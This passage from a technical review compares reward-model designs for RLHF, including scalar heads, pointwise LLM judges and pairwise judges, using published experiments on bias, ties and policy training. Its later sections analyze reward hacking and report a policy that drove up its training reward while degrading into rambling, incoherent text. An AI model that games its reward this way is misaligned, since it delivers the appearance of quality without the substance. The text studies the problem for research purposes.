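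The researchers then ranked four responses to each prompt, once with the fixed order and once with scores averaged over the ten orders. The top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. That range probably overstates the effect of option order, because repeating a fixed order at a temperature of 0 gives nearly the same whole-number score every time. Several responses can therefore tie for first place, and averaging over ten orders breaks those ties. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, had a different top response on 21% to 38% of prompts, which suggests that something other than a preference for certain positions contributed to the changes. Averaging over about five orders gave most of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that averaging over ten did.

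### How much instruction the judge receives

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the length of the judges' instructions. Ten reasoning models judged whether 600 answers to very hard questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam were correct. Each judge saw one answer and the verified solution. The base prompt gave a minimal instruction, the short prompt added detail and four examples, and the long prompt added principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples. Every model used each prompt at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 12,000 verdicts per prompt.

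Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. The middle two columns of the table follow from their error totals and leniency rates.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

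Accuracy barely changed under the long prompt, but judges accepted about 80 fewer wrong answers and rejected 150 more correct ones. A policy trained on the judges' verdicts would therefore receive different rewards, and a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the difference.

The long prompt changed the standard as well as adding detail. It told judges to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to reject any response with a critical error. Some of the additional rejections may have been right under that standard. The study would still count many of them as mistakes, because whenever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort gave an answer the same verdict, the study used that verdict as the correct label. The researchers labeled only the other 47 answers by hand.

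The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Under all three prompts, about 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were cases where it accepted an answer it should have rejected. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the model may have favored the answers because another Gemini model wrote them. Reasoning effort made no significant difference.

In a separate task, the same models rated the toxicity of single sentences, and the researchers compared the ratings with human ones on a scale from 1 to 7. Changing only the scale in the prompt moved a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of the instability came from a scale from −3 to 3, on which the judges overrated toxicity, perhaps because they read 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. The judges saw each sentence alone, so comparison with other sentences cannot explain the shift.

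Pairwise judges depend on their prompts too. Yagubyan tried a second wording on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 combinations of judge and question. The second wording also told the judge to think step by step, so it was more than a paraphrase. Each majority rested on only 20 trials, so some could have changed by chance, but Yagubyan did not run the same wording twice to see how many would.

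### Which context each design excludes

| Design | Can another response change the score or verdict? | Can the judging prompt change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward head | No | No, it has none |
| Pointwise LLM judge | No, if its input contains no other answers | Yes |
| Pairwise judge | Yes | Yes |

Comparator context and prompt context cause different problems. A rubric may distort some scores more than others even when every response is scored with the same rubric in the same order. A pairwise judge's comparator, however, can change from one response to the next, and swap averaging cannot correct for that.

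Prompt context is also easier to study than comparator context. A developer can rewrite a rubric and rescore the same responses, but the comparators change during training as the policy produces new responses, so there is no fixed set to audit.

None of the four studies tested a scalar head, which has no rubric to reorder and no scale to relabel. But its labelers' instructions can still affect it. If an AI judge with a long, strict prompt labeled the training pairs, some of that strictness would end up in the head's weights, and a developer could change it only by retraining.

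A scalar head's input also includes the user's side of the conversation, so if a user pastes in another chatbot's answer and asks for a better one, that answer can affect the score.

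## Agreement with human preference labels

The experiments that vary the order of responses, the other responses shown, or the prompt measure how much a judge's verdict changes, but not which verdict is right. To find that out, researchers usually check how often the judge agrees with human labels. But context affects people's judgments too, so whether pointwise or pairwise scoring agrees with the labels more often depends partly on how researchers collected them.

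### Seeing one option or both

People can prefer one of two options when they see each alone and the other when they see them together. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 on average for the larger one and $19 for the intact one. People who saw only one offered $20 for the larger one and $24 for the intact one.

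Hsee's explanation is that some properties are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone recognizes a torn cover as a defect. People can judge the number of entries more easily when they can compare it with a second dictionary's.

People who label a pair of responses see both, as a pairwise judge does, while people who rate a single response see only that one, as a pointwise model does. Suppose a test set included the two dictionaries and labeled the larger one better because people who saw both preferred it. A pointwise model that valued each dictionary exactly as the people who saw only one did would get this pair wrong, while a pairwise judge could get it right. If the label came instead from people who saw only one dictionary, the pointwise model would get the pair right and the pairwise judge could get it wrong.

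Neither label is automatically better. A buyer will eventually notice missing entries, so the comparison revealed something useful. But a chatbot user usually sees only one response, so a flaw that is noticeable only in comparison may never matter. And as with any pairwise verdict, it is unclear from the label whether the other option gave the labeler information or caused a contrast effect.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

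Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and pairwise preferences for responses by Alpaca-7B, a small open model. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo rated each response alone from 1 to 7, and also compared responses in pairs, choosing one or "equal". The researchers then converted each pair of ratings into a preference by checking which was higher.

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of the 500 pairs judged by people and 59.4% of the 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Verdicts chosen at random from the three options would disagree 67% of the time, so ratings predicted comparisons only slightly better than chance.

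Seeing both responses may explain only part of this disagreement. Two equal ratings count as a disagreement if the labeler picked a winner in the comparison. The researchers also recorded "equal" whenever GPT-3.5-Turbo's choice changed with the order of the responses, so position effects add to its disagreement total. People disagree even when they use the same method. On average, one person's rating differed by 1.08 points from the rounded average of three others, which is enough to reverse many close pairs. Pairs with conflicting verdicts were closer in perceived quality than the rest. Comparing the 58% disagreement with the disagreement between two rounds of ratings would show how much of it is noise.

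In at least one pair, people rated the denser response higher but preferred the more accurate one when they compared the two. Reading the responses side by side seems to have helped, as it did with the dictionaries.

The kind of human label also affected which reward model appeared better. The researchers trained one scalar head on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each head then picked the highest-scoring of several Alpaca-7B responses. When people compared responses in pairs, the head trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points over Alpaca-7B alone, and the head trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated responses one at a time, the gains were 4 points for the head trained on comparisons and 5 for the head trained on ratings.

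Both heads read one response at a time, so this difference came from the labels and the training loss. The head trained on ratings led by only 1 point, but the other head's 6-point lead disappeared when the evaluation changed. Agreement with side-by-side labels therefore partly measures how closely a model imitates side-by-side judgment. This may explain some of GPT-4o's 17-point advantage for pairwise judging on MT-Bench, where people also compared two answers.

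### Ties and bunched scores

The frequent ties described earlier also put prompted pointwise judges at a disadvantage on labeled pairs. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) measured these ties in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, using 12 judge models and 5,000 prompts from a public preference dataset. Each judge scored every response ten times, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10.

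The scores varied between runs. Even for the most stable judges, only 70% to 80% of scores matched the judge's most common score, and for some small judges only 40% to 50% did. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. Preferred responses often averaged above 8 out of 10, and two of the strongest judges gave rejected responses averages between 7 and 8. The researchers suggest that most responses look good when a judge has nothing to compare them with.

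The table gives how often each judge scored the preferred response higher than the other, and how often it scored the preferred response at least as high. The difference between these figures is the share of ties. The table also gives each judge's accuracy on the pairs without ties.

| Judge | Ties, 1–5 scale | Accuracy without ties | Ties, 1–10 scale | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
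| Llama 70B | 43% | 87% | 27% | 84% |
| Selene 70B | 44% | 89% | 34% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 52% | 74% | 44% | 70% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69% | 55% | 34% | 52% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 60% | 52% | 31% | 50% |

The strongest judges were usually right when they gave the two responses different scores, so ties were their main problem. The two smallest judges in the table did little better than guessing even without ties, and a finer scale would not help them. GPT-4 supplied the labels, so these figures measure agreement with another AI model, not with people.

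Girrbach and colleagues tested three ways to get a finer-grained score from the same judge, including the probability-weighted average that Tripathi and colleagues also used.

Suppose a judge's most likely score is 8 for each of two responses, each with 70% probability. If the other 30% is on 9 for one response and on 7 for the other, the probability-weighted average scores are 8.3 and 7.7, which breaks the tie. Another method asks the judge whether the response is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The last method trains a probe, a small classifier, on the judge's internal activations at the point where it would write its rating.

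The table shows average accuracy on ten sets of labeled pairs. For written scores, the researchers broke ties at random.

| Judge | Written score, 1–10 | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 79–80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

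Weighted scores helped three judges by 4 to 6 points but hurt Qwen3 14B, whose probabilities were poorly calibrated. On the human labels from MT-Bench, weighting raised the accuracy of the same three judges only from 65% to 67% or 68%. Prometheus 2 did not follow the new prompts.

The probe results warrant more caution. The probes reached 88% to 90% on JudgeBench with Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B, while no other method exceeded 69% with either model. On a set of long-form answers, the probes did worse than written scores. They may rely on a cue specific to some of the datasets, or the table may contain an error.

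Finer scores also help rank a group of responses, as GRPO requires. The researchers had GPT-5-mini rank responses from 22 models to each of 1,000 prompts. Weighted scores raised Llama's rank correlation with GPT-5-mini from 0.30 to 0.45 (1 is perfect agreement) and Selene's from 0.40 to 0.48.

All the judges in these comparisons read one response at a time, so the results don't show whether finer scores are enough for pointwise judging to match pairwise judging. Jeong and colleagues' RewardBench test, described earlier, suggests they are not, because pairwise judging still outperformed weighted pointwise scores for all four models.

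### Training a pointwise judge on comparisons

*IRPM* trains a pointwise LLM judge on pairs by extending the Bradley–Terry model to scores that vary between runs. If $s_c$ and $s_r$ are random draws of the judge's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, the probability of preferring the chosen one is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(s_c - s_r)\big].$$

The training data came from HelpSteer3, a set of more than 40,000 response pairs in which people marked which response was better and by how much. The researchers dropped the pairs with weak preferences, which left about 21,000. For a smaller judge, this raised average accuracy by about 2 points. That fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that conflicting verdicts are more common on close pairs.

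The *IRPM* judge learns from nearly the same training signal as Jian and colleagues' judge, described earlier. It writes four critiques of each response, each ending in a score from 0 to 10. A score earns +1 if it falls on the correct side of the other response's average score and −1 otherwise. GRPO then normalizes the rewards separately for each set of four.

Suppose the chosen response gets scores of 8, 7, 5 and 8, and the rejected one gets 6, 5, 8 and 5. The averages are 7 and 6. The rewards for the chosen response are +1, +1, −1 and +1, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 and +0.58. Training therefore makes the critique that led to the chosen response's 5 less likely, along with the critique that led to the rejected response's 8.

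If people marked the chosen response as "much better", the judge has to score it more than one point above the other response's average. The chosen response then needs a score above 7 instead of above 6, so the judge's 7 also earns −1.

Rewarding each score by its estimated probability of winning, $\sigma(s_c - s_r)$ averaged over the opposing scores, would follow the formula more directly. When the researchers tried it, training collapsed. Widening the gap between scores always increased the reward slightly, even after the judge had the order right, and GRPO magnified those small gains by dividing by the standard deviation. As a result, the scores drifted to the ends of the scale.

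Developers give Jian and colleagues' judge, PaTaRM, general criteria for each type of task, such as correctness for math, and the judge also writes its own criteria for the particular prompt and response. A score earns 1.2 points if it falls on the correct side of the opposing response's average score, or 1.4 if the margin is more than 2.

They also tried a constant reward of 1.3 for any margin, and the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy collapsed late in training. They argue that the gaps between good and bad responses became fragile because even a tiny lead earned full reward. In *IRPM*, the constant reward was stable and the one that grew with the margin failed. The two results are compatible if a judge needs some incentive to separate responses clearly but not to keep widening the gap. Two studies with different data and training setups are not enough to establish this.

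PaTaRM's training also lowered the 8-billion-parameter judge's average score for chosen responses from 7.8 to 6.7, and for rejected ones from 4.5 to 2.0. The judge learned to give low scores to weak responses without seeing stronger ones beside them, although it had already separated the two groups by about 3 points after an earlier stage of training.

Jian and colleagues also tested robustness to wrong labels by randomly reversing some of them. Reversing 20% of the labels hardly affected a standard pairwise judge, which reached a final accuracy of 87.2%, compared with 86.5% on clean labels. With half the labels reversed, its accuracy fell to chance, while PaTaRM's dropped and then partly recovered. Labels reversed half the time contain no information about which response is better, so PaTaRM's recovery can only reflect ability it already had.

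### The same data and base model

*IRPM* compares a scalar head, a pointwise LLM judge and a pairwise judge, all trained from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 pairs. Most studies lack this comparison. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors and ignores style. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, math and coding.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training, one response | 76.8% | 68.9% | 72.9% |
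| Scalar head | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Pointwise LLM judge | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Pairwise judge | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |

On average, the pairwise judge beat the scalar head by 6.1 points, and the pointwise LLM judge achieved nearly all of that gain without seeing the other response. This suggests that when studies compare only a scalar head with a pairwise judge, much of the judge's advantage comes from its ability to write out reasoning.

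The average combines opposite results from the benchmarks, though. The pairwise judge led by 4.7 points on RM-Bench, which has 4,000 items, while the pointwise judge led by 3.5 points on JudgeBench. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so that lead amounts to about 12 pairs and could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that seeing both responses still helped on RM-Bench.

A further test with Qwen3-8B used the same number of samples per training pair for both designs. The pairwise judge led in all three settings, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. A pointwise version trained to write only a score was 2.4 points less accurate on average than the version that wrote critiques, which again suggests that written reasoning helps.

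Jian and colleagues ran an even closer comparison by using one judge, PaTaRM, to evaluate responses both alone and side by side. They trained it only on single responses, then gave it a prompt with two responses and no further training.

| Judge and benchmark | Reads one response | Reads both |
|---|---|---|
| PaTaRM 8B, RewardBench | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| PaTaRM 8B, RM-Bench | 78.7% | 81.9% |
| PaTaRM 14B, RewardBench | 87.2% | 89.7% |
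| PaTaRM 14B, RM-Bench | 80.3% | 82.8% |

Reading both responses raised accuracy by 2.5 to 3.2 points, well above the variation of less than 0.5 points between repeated runs. The weights are identical, so differences in training cannot explain the gain. Ties might explain some of it, but the paper doesn't report how often the pointwise scores were equal. In *IRPM*, 5.1% of RM-Bench pairs tied. Neither paper matches the length of the judge's reasoning. A pointwise judge writes a separate text for each response, while a pairwise judge covers both in one, so the amount of reasoning per pair may differ.

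The gain on RM-Bench was largest in open-ended chat, about 8 points for both judge sizes. Accuracy on safety questions fell by 1.6 to 2.7 points. A judge may need a second response for comparison to tell a good chat answer from a slightly better one, but may not need it to recognize that a response helps with something dangerous.

An example from Jian and colleagues shows another way that reading both responses can help. A user asks for a very easy way to clean a showerhead. One response suggests soaking it in vinegar, and the other suggests scrubbing it with a brush. When PaTaRM scored them separately, it generated criteria for simplicity and safety both times, but it added comprehensiveness only for the brush response, which got 4 out of 10 on that criterion. The vinegar response got 8.3 overall and the brush response 4.8. When PaTaRM compared them together, it generated one list of criteria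 for both. It preferred the vinegar response either way, but the separate scores show that context independence does not ensure that a judge applies the same criteria to every response.

In the distractor experiments, tone swayed prompted pairwise judges more easily than pointwise ones. But on RM-Bench, where judges that favor style score lower, reading both responses improved accuracy. Training may have taught the judges tested there to resist some stylistic cues, though RM-Bench does not include the assertive or sycophantic rewrites that Tripathi and colleagues used.

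Jian and colleagues trained two scalar heads from the same base models and on the same data as PaTaRM. The scalar heads were 2.0 and 2.7 points more accurate than PaTaRM on RewardBench but 8.4 and 9.4 points less accurate on RM-Bench. On RM-Bench's hardest items, both scalar heads scored 56.2%, while PaTaRM scored 74.7% and 73.0%. Whether scalar heads or pointwise LLM judges are more accurate therefore depends on the benchmark, even with the same base model and training data.

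### Human votes and correct answers

RM-Bench and JudgeBench do not measure human preference directly. Preference Proxy Evaluations, another benchmark used in *IRPM*, measures human preference and correctness separately. One part contains 10,200 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. The other contains 12,700 pairs where a known answer or a test determines the correct response.

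| Judge | Design | Training pairs | Human votes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | Scalar head | 237,000 | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar head | 80,000 | 56.6% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Pairwise | 237,000 | 64.7% | 59.8% |
| J1-Qwen-32B | Pairwise | 22,000 | 66.8% | 76.8% |
| IRPM-32B, one score | Pointwise LLM judge | 21,000 | 64.3% | 70.0% |
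| IRPM-32B, average of eight scores | Pointwise LLM judge | 21,000 | 66.1% | 77.3% |

A scalar head, which scores each answer alone, agreed most with human votes, even though the voters had seen both answers. It beat DeepSeek's pairwise judge, which is the same size and was trained on the same number of pairs, by 3.6 points. Evidently, a judge that sees both answers won't necessarily agree more closely with people who also saw both. Most of the judges were trained on different data, so the table doesn't establish which design is better, but it does show that different models do best on human votes and on correctness. Judges that reason in writing did best on correctness, where they can check the work.

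Averaging eight scores for each response brought IRPM close to J1 on the human votes. It also cut the share of tied pairs across the benchmarks from 8.2% to 0.5%. This requires eight judge calls per response, and J1 did not get the same extra calls in the comparison.

### From agreement to training rewards

A more accurate judge does not necessarily produce a better policy. Jian and colleagues tested this, and their best-controlled test used reward models to choose among responses, without training a policy. Two models each wrote eight responses to every prompt, and a reward model picked one from each set. With responses from Qwen3-4B, a small model, PaTaRM 8B's picks won 20.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 14.7% for a scalar head with the same base model and training data, and 14.2% for random picks. With responses from the stronger GPT-4o-mini, both methods' picks won about 59.9%.

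They then trained policies with GRPO. The reward model was either PaTaRM 8B or Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, which has a scalar head. The table gives scores on IFEval, which checks verifiable instructions, and InfoBench, which breaks each instruction into smaller requirements.

| Policy | Benchmark | Before training | Scalar reward | PaTaRM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 40.1 | 46.7 | 49.2 |
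| Qwen2.5-7B | InfoBench | 66.7 | 78.7 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | IFEval | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | InfoBench | 86.7 | 87.8 | 89.2 |

PaTaRM led in each case, but the two reward models had different base models and training data. PaTaRM also received criteria written for instruction-following tasks, which a scalar head cannot use. The experiment did not include a pairwise judge.

*IRPM* tested pairwise judges as training rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the WebInstruct dataset and measuring its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which started at 47.9%. With one IRPM score per response, accuracy rose to 54.0%, higher than with the pairwise judge RRM or a scalar head. IRPM needed the average of four scores per response, which raised accuracy to 56.6%, to beat another pairwise judge, RM-R1. *IRPM* describes four scores as using the same computing budget as the pairwise judges. But RRM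 had learned from 420,000 pairs and RM-R1 from 73,000, so the results do not isolate the effect of reading one response.

The difference in speed is clearer, because a separate timing test used the same base model (Qwen3-32B), data and hardware for all three designs.

| Reward model | Hours to train it | Hours to train the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Pointwise LLM judge (IRPM) | 82 | 47 | 129 |
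| Pairwise judge (RM-R1) | 60 | 108 | 168 |

The pointwise judge took longer to train than the pairwise one but saved 61 hours in policy training. A developer who reuses the judge for several policies would save more. The scalar head used by far the least compute, which may matter more than a few points of accuracy to developers who train often.

*Think Before You Score*, a study of reward models for image generation, used pointwise rewards for policy training because pairwise verdicts changed with the order of the images and required more computation.

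## Training against a fixed reference answer: the Pairwise-RL experiments

Pairwise-RL, ByteDance's version of PPO, uses a pairwise judge in place of a scalar head. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for the change in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*. Scalar scores are hard to keep on the same scale across prompts, so a score of 3 may mark a good response to one prompt and a poor response to another. Developers also build scalar heads from models that learned to generate text, which is a different task from ranking it.

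In Pairwise-RL, the judge compares each response from the policy with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. The reward is the estimated probability that the policy's response is better.

### A judge that answers yes or no

The judge reads the prompt, both responses and a question asking whether one response is better than the other. Developers can add a rule for judging a particular prompt, but they usually leave it out. The judge answers "yes" or "no" without writing any reasoning, and the researchers read the probability it gives to each word. They trained it on 261,760 human-labeled comparisons, with the correct word as the target.

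Models often favor one position after pretraining, so each training batch included every pair in both orders. The training loss also penalized inconsistency with the term $0.1\,(p_1 - p_2)^2$, where $p_1$ is the probability of "yes" when the question is whether response $y$ beats the reference $y^*$, and $p_2$ is the probability of "no" when the question is whether $y^*$ beats $y$. A consistent judge gives the same value for both.

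Suppose people preferred $y$, and the judge gives $p_1 = 0.80$ and $p_2 = 0.60$. The ordinary loss averages 0.37 over the two orders, and the penalty adds only 0.004. Xu and colleagues kept the penalty small to preserve some difference between the positions.

During policy training, the reward is the average of the two probabilities:

$$r(y \mid y^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 + p_2).$$

In the example, the reward is 0.70. This swap averaging also cancels any general preference for the word "yes". If the response is identical to the reference, both questions are the same text, so the two probabilities sum to 1 and the reward is exactly 0.5.

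### Accuracy of the two reward models

The researchers compared this judge with a scalar reward model on three sets of labeled pairs, including an internal Chinese dataset similar to the training data and a set with unfamiliar prompts.

| Test set | Pairwise, one order | Pairwise, other order | Pairwise, both orders | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training data | 68.3% | 68.4% | 69.5% | 65.8% |
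| Unfamiliar prompts | 74.4% | 70.5% | 74.4% | 70.9% |
| RewardBench | 89.5% | 90.2% | 91.0% | comparable |

The pairwise judge led by 3.7 points on the familiar data and 3.5 on the unfamiliar prompts. Neither model writes out reasoning, so reasoning cannot explain the lead, as it might in many other studies. But the models differ in their output as well as their input, because the pairwise judge uses the pretrained model's own word probabilities while the scalar model has a new last layer. Testing a judge that reads one response and answers "yes" or "no" to whether it is good would show how much the difference in output matters.

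Some of the gain also came from averaging the two orders. On familiar data, the judge was about 2.5 points more accurate than the scalar model with a single order, and averaging added about 1 more point. Training on both orders had not removed the position effect, since the judge's accuracy on unfamiliar prompts differed by almost 4 points between the orders. In the worse order, it was slightly less accurate than the scalar model.

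### The trained policies

Xu and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter ByteDance model with standard PPO and with the pairwise version. The table gives the overall score on the company's internal tests and scores on eight public benchmarks.

| Test | Standard PPO | Pairwise PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests, overall | 50.9 | 52.3 | +1.4 |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning from unfamiliar rules) | 50.2 | 54.2 | +4.0 |
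| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 52.1 | 55.1 | +3.0 |
| IFEval (verifiable instructions) | 84.3 | 86.7 | +2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 74.1 | 74.9 | +0.8 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 82.5 | 82.9 | +0.4 |
| C-Eval (many subjects, in Chinese) | 88.3 | 88.4 | +0.1 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 90.5 | 90.0 | −0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 47.4 | 45.9 | −1.5 |

On the internal tests, the largest gains were in basic language tasks (3.0 points), long texts (2.5) and reasoning (2.4). Internal coding scores rose by 0.8 points but LiveCodeBench scores fell, so the effect on coding is unclear.

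The researchers credit the gains in instruction following and language tasks to the judge's greater accuracy. That is plausible, but accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't reliably predict how well a judge trains a policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained creative-writing policies with two kinds of pairwise judge. Judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, judges that gave only a verdict produced the policy whose peak rating from a larger judge was higher. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the larger judge gave only verdicts too, which may have favored policies trained by similar judges. Even so, the result is a reason not to credit Pairwise-RL's policy gains to 3 or 4 points of judge accuracy without a direct test.

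### How the reference answer changes the result

The reference answer, which Xu and colleagues call the "ground truth", comes from the model itself. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled several responses to each prompt from the starting model, scored them with a pointwise reward model, and kept the highest-scoring one. This avoids human annotation and gives the judge references that resemble the policy's own responses. It also means a pointwise model still influences the training.

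They varied the selection rule with a smaller model and a different set of internal tests.

| Reference answer | Overall | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 5 samples | 40.1 | 40.6 | 16.6 |
| One random sample | 39.2 | 37.4 | 18.6 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 | 41.0 | 16.6 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 | 40.3 | 15.9 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 | 42.9 | 16.7 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 17.3 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 | 40.4 | 16.1 |
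| Best of 50 | 41.2 | 39.9 | 16.7 |

Changing the reference answer moved the overall score by up to 2.5 points, compared with a gain of 1.4 from switching to pairwise training in the main experiment. The models and tests differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a poor reference could plausibly cancel the gain from pairwise training.

A stronger reference leaves the policy more room to improve, because responses that nearly always beat a weak reference all get almost the same reward. A small increase in the log-odds of winning raises the win probability by about a quarter of that increase when the policy's response and the reference are evenly matched, but by only about a hundredth of it when the policy already wins 99% of the time.

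The reference should also be about equally good on every prompt. A single random sample may be excellent for one prompt and poor for the next, so a 70% chance of beating it can reflect very different response quality. The researchers think the worst of five samples worked better than a random sample because it is more consistently bad. Pairwise-RL therefore still has a version of the scale problem it was meant to solve, because the scale now depends on the reference.

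The researchers attribute the decline after best of 30 to errors in the pointwise model that picks the references. With more samples, the top-scoring response is more likely to be one the model overrates. This effect is real, but the drop is only 0.5 points. Reasoning scores fell by 2.9 points between best of 30 and best of 40, while coding scores followed no clear trend. These swings suggest that differences of 2 or 3 points in one category can arise by chance, which also weakens the evidence for some of the gains in the main experiment.

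In Munos and colleagues' summarization experiment, the policy trained only against the starting model was the weakest in the study. Selecting the best of many samples gives a stronger reference, but that reference still does not improve as the policy does. Xu and colleagues did not test references that changed during training.

Other developers choose references differently. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports on training a companion chatbot. Its developers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write and grade responses to emotional conversations, and used those graded 3 out of 5 as references. They also dropped prompts where the policy already scored consistently well against the reference, since it had little left to learn from them. Wang and colleagues compare each response with a few anchor responses from a separate reference policy, which the next section covers.

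### Letting the value function see the reference

PPO uses a value function to predict the reward, but in Pairwise-RL the reward depends on a reference answer that the policy never sees. Xu and colleagues worried that a value function with access to the reference would give the policy misleading signals. Without access, the value function would have to predict the result of a comparison with an unseen answer.

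The Pairwise-RL experiments included both versions. In the version without access, the value function learned to predict the scores of a pointwise model trained to imitate the pairwise judge. The policy's reward came from the pairwise judge in both versions.

| Category | Value function sees the reference | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 39.5 | 36.8 |
| Math | 36.4 | 34.0 |
| Coding | 18.9 | 15.8 |
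| Knowledge | 58.6 | 55.7 |
| Language | 59.5 | 57.2 |
| Instruction following | 38.0 | 38.4 |

Hiding the reference lowered five of the six scores by 2.3 to 3.1 points. The researchers attribute the drop to the imitation step, because a pointwise model cannot compare two responses directly. The training loss may also have contributed. As the paper writes it, the difference between the pointwise scores of $y$ and $y^*$ should match the pairwise win probability. For two identical responses, the difference is 0 but the win probability is 0.5, so no pointwise model can make them match. Matching the difference to the log-odds of winning would have avoided this problem.

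The test therefore shows that the value function did better with the reference than with this particular substitute, but not that a policy learns more from pairwise rewards than from pointwise ones. The researchers' original worry seems to have been unnecessary, since the reference is fixed before the policy responds and acts as extra information about the prompt.

### The claim about reward hacking

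Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure. Xu and colleagues attribute their gains in reasoning mainly to less reward hacking. They argue that comparing responses with a reference discourages the policy from exploiting details that do not affect quality.

They do not measure reward hacking directly, though. That would require tracking the training reward alongside an independent measure of quality and showing that the two come apart under standard PPO but stay together under the pairwise version. Their evidence is the final benchmark scores, and the two versions differ in several ways:

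| Part of training | Standard PPO | Pairwise PPO |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward model reads | One response | The response and a reference |
| What it outputs | A scalar score | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" |
| Reward | The score, with no fixed limits | A win probability from 0 to 1 |
| Calls per response | 1 | 2, one in each order |
| Value function | Sees no reference | Sees the reference |

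The researchers' main theoretical argument concerns the reward's limited range. When a response already beats the reference easily, the win probability barely rises, so the policy has little reason to keep pushing on that prompt. In an appendix, they derive an approximate limit on how far one update can move the policy:

$$\mathrm{KL} \lesssim \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[A^2]\,\big(\mathrm{Tr}\,F\big)^2,$$

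where $\alpha$ is the step size, $A$ is the advantage and $F$ is a matrix that measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its weights. Halving every advantage cuts the limit to a quarter. But nothing in this argument requires a judge that reads two responses. The same paper gives the equivalent reward for a scalar model, $\sigma(r_y - r_{y^*})$, which flattens in the same way.

The KL penalty also complicates the comparison. The paper gives a single coefficient, 0.001, and justifies this low value by the robustness of the pairwise judge. If standard PPO used the same coefficient, its penalty was at most a quarter as strong relative to the reward, because a gain of 1 in a scalar score adds 1 to the reward in standard PPO but at most 0.25 to a win probability.

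### Adding a reference to a scalar model

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the scalar version of this reward, which they call Preference as Reward, in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO and a scalar head that picked the better response in about 70% of test pairs. The references were samples from the starting model. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, compared the trained policies with the starting model.

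| Reward from the same scalar head | Win rate, corrected for length | Average length | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid of the score minus the reference's score | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

With the raw score, the training reward kept rising while the policy's responses deteriorated into incoherent or rambling text. Using the reference and the sigmoid prevented this, although the reward model still scored each response alone. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the reward within limits, since simple rescaling did almost as well.

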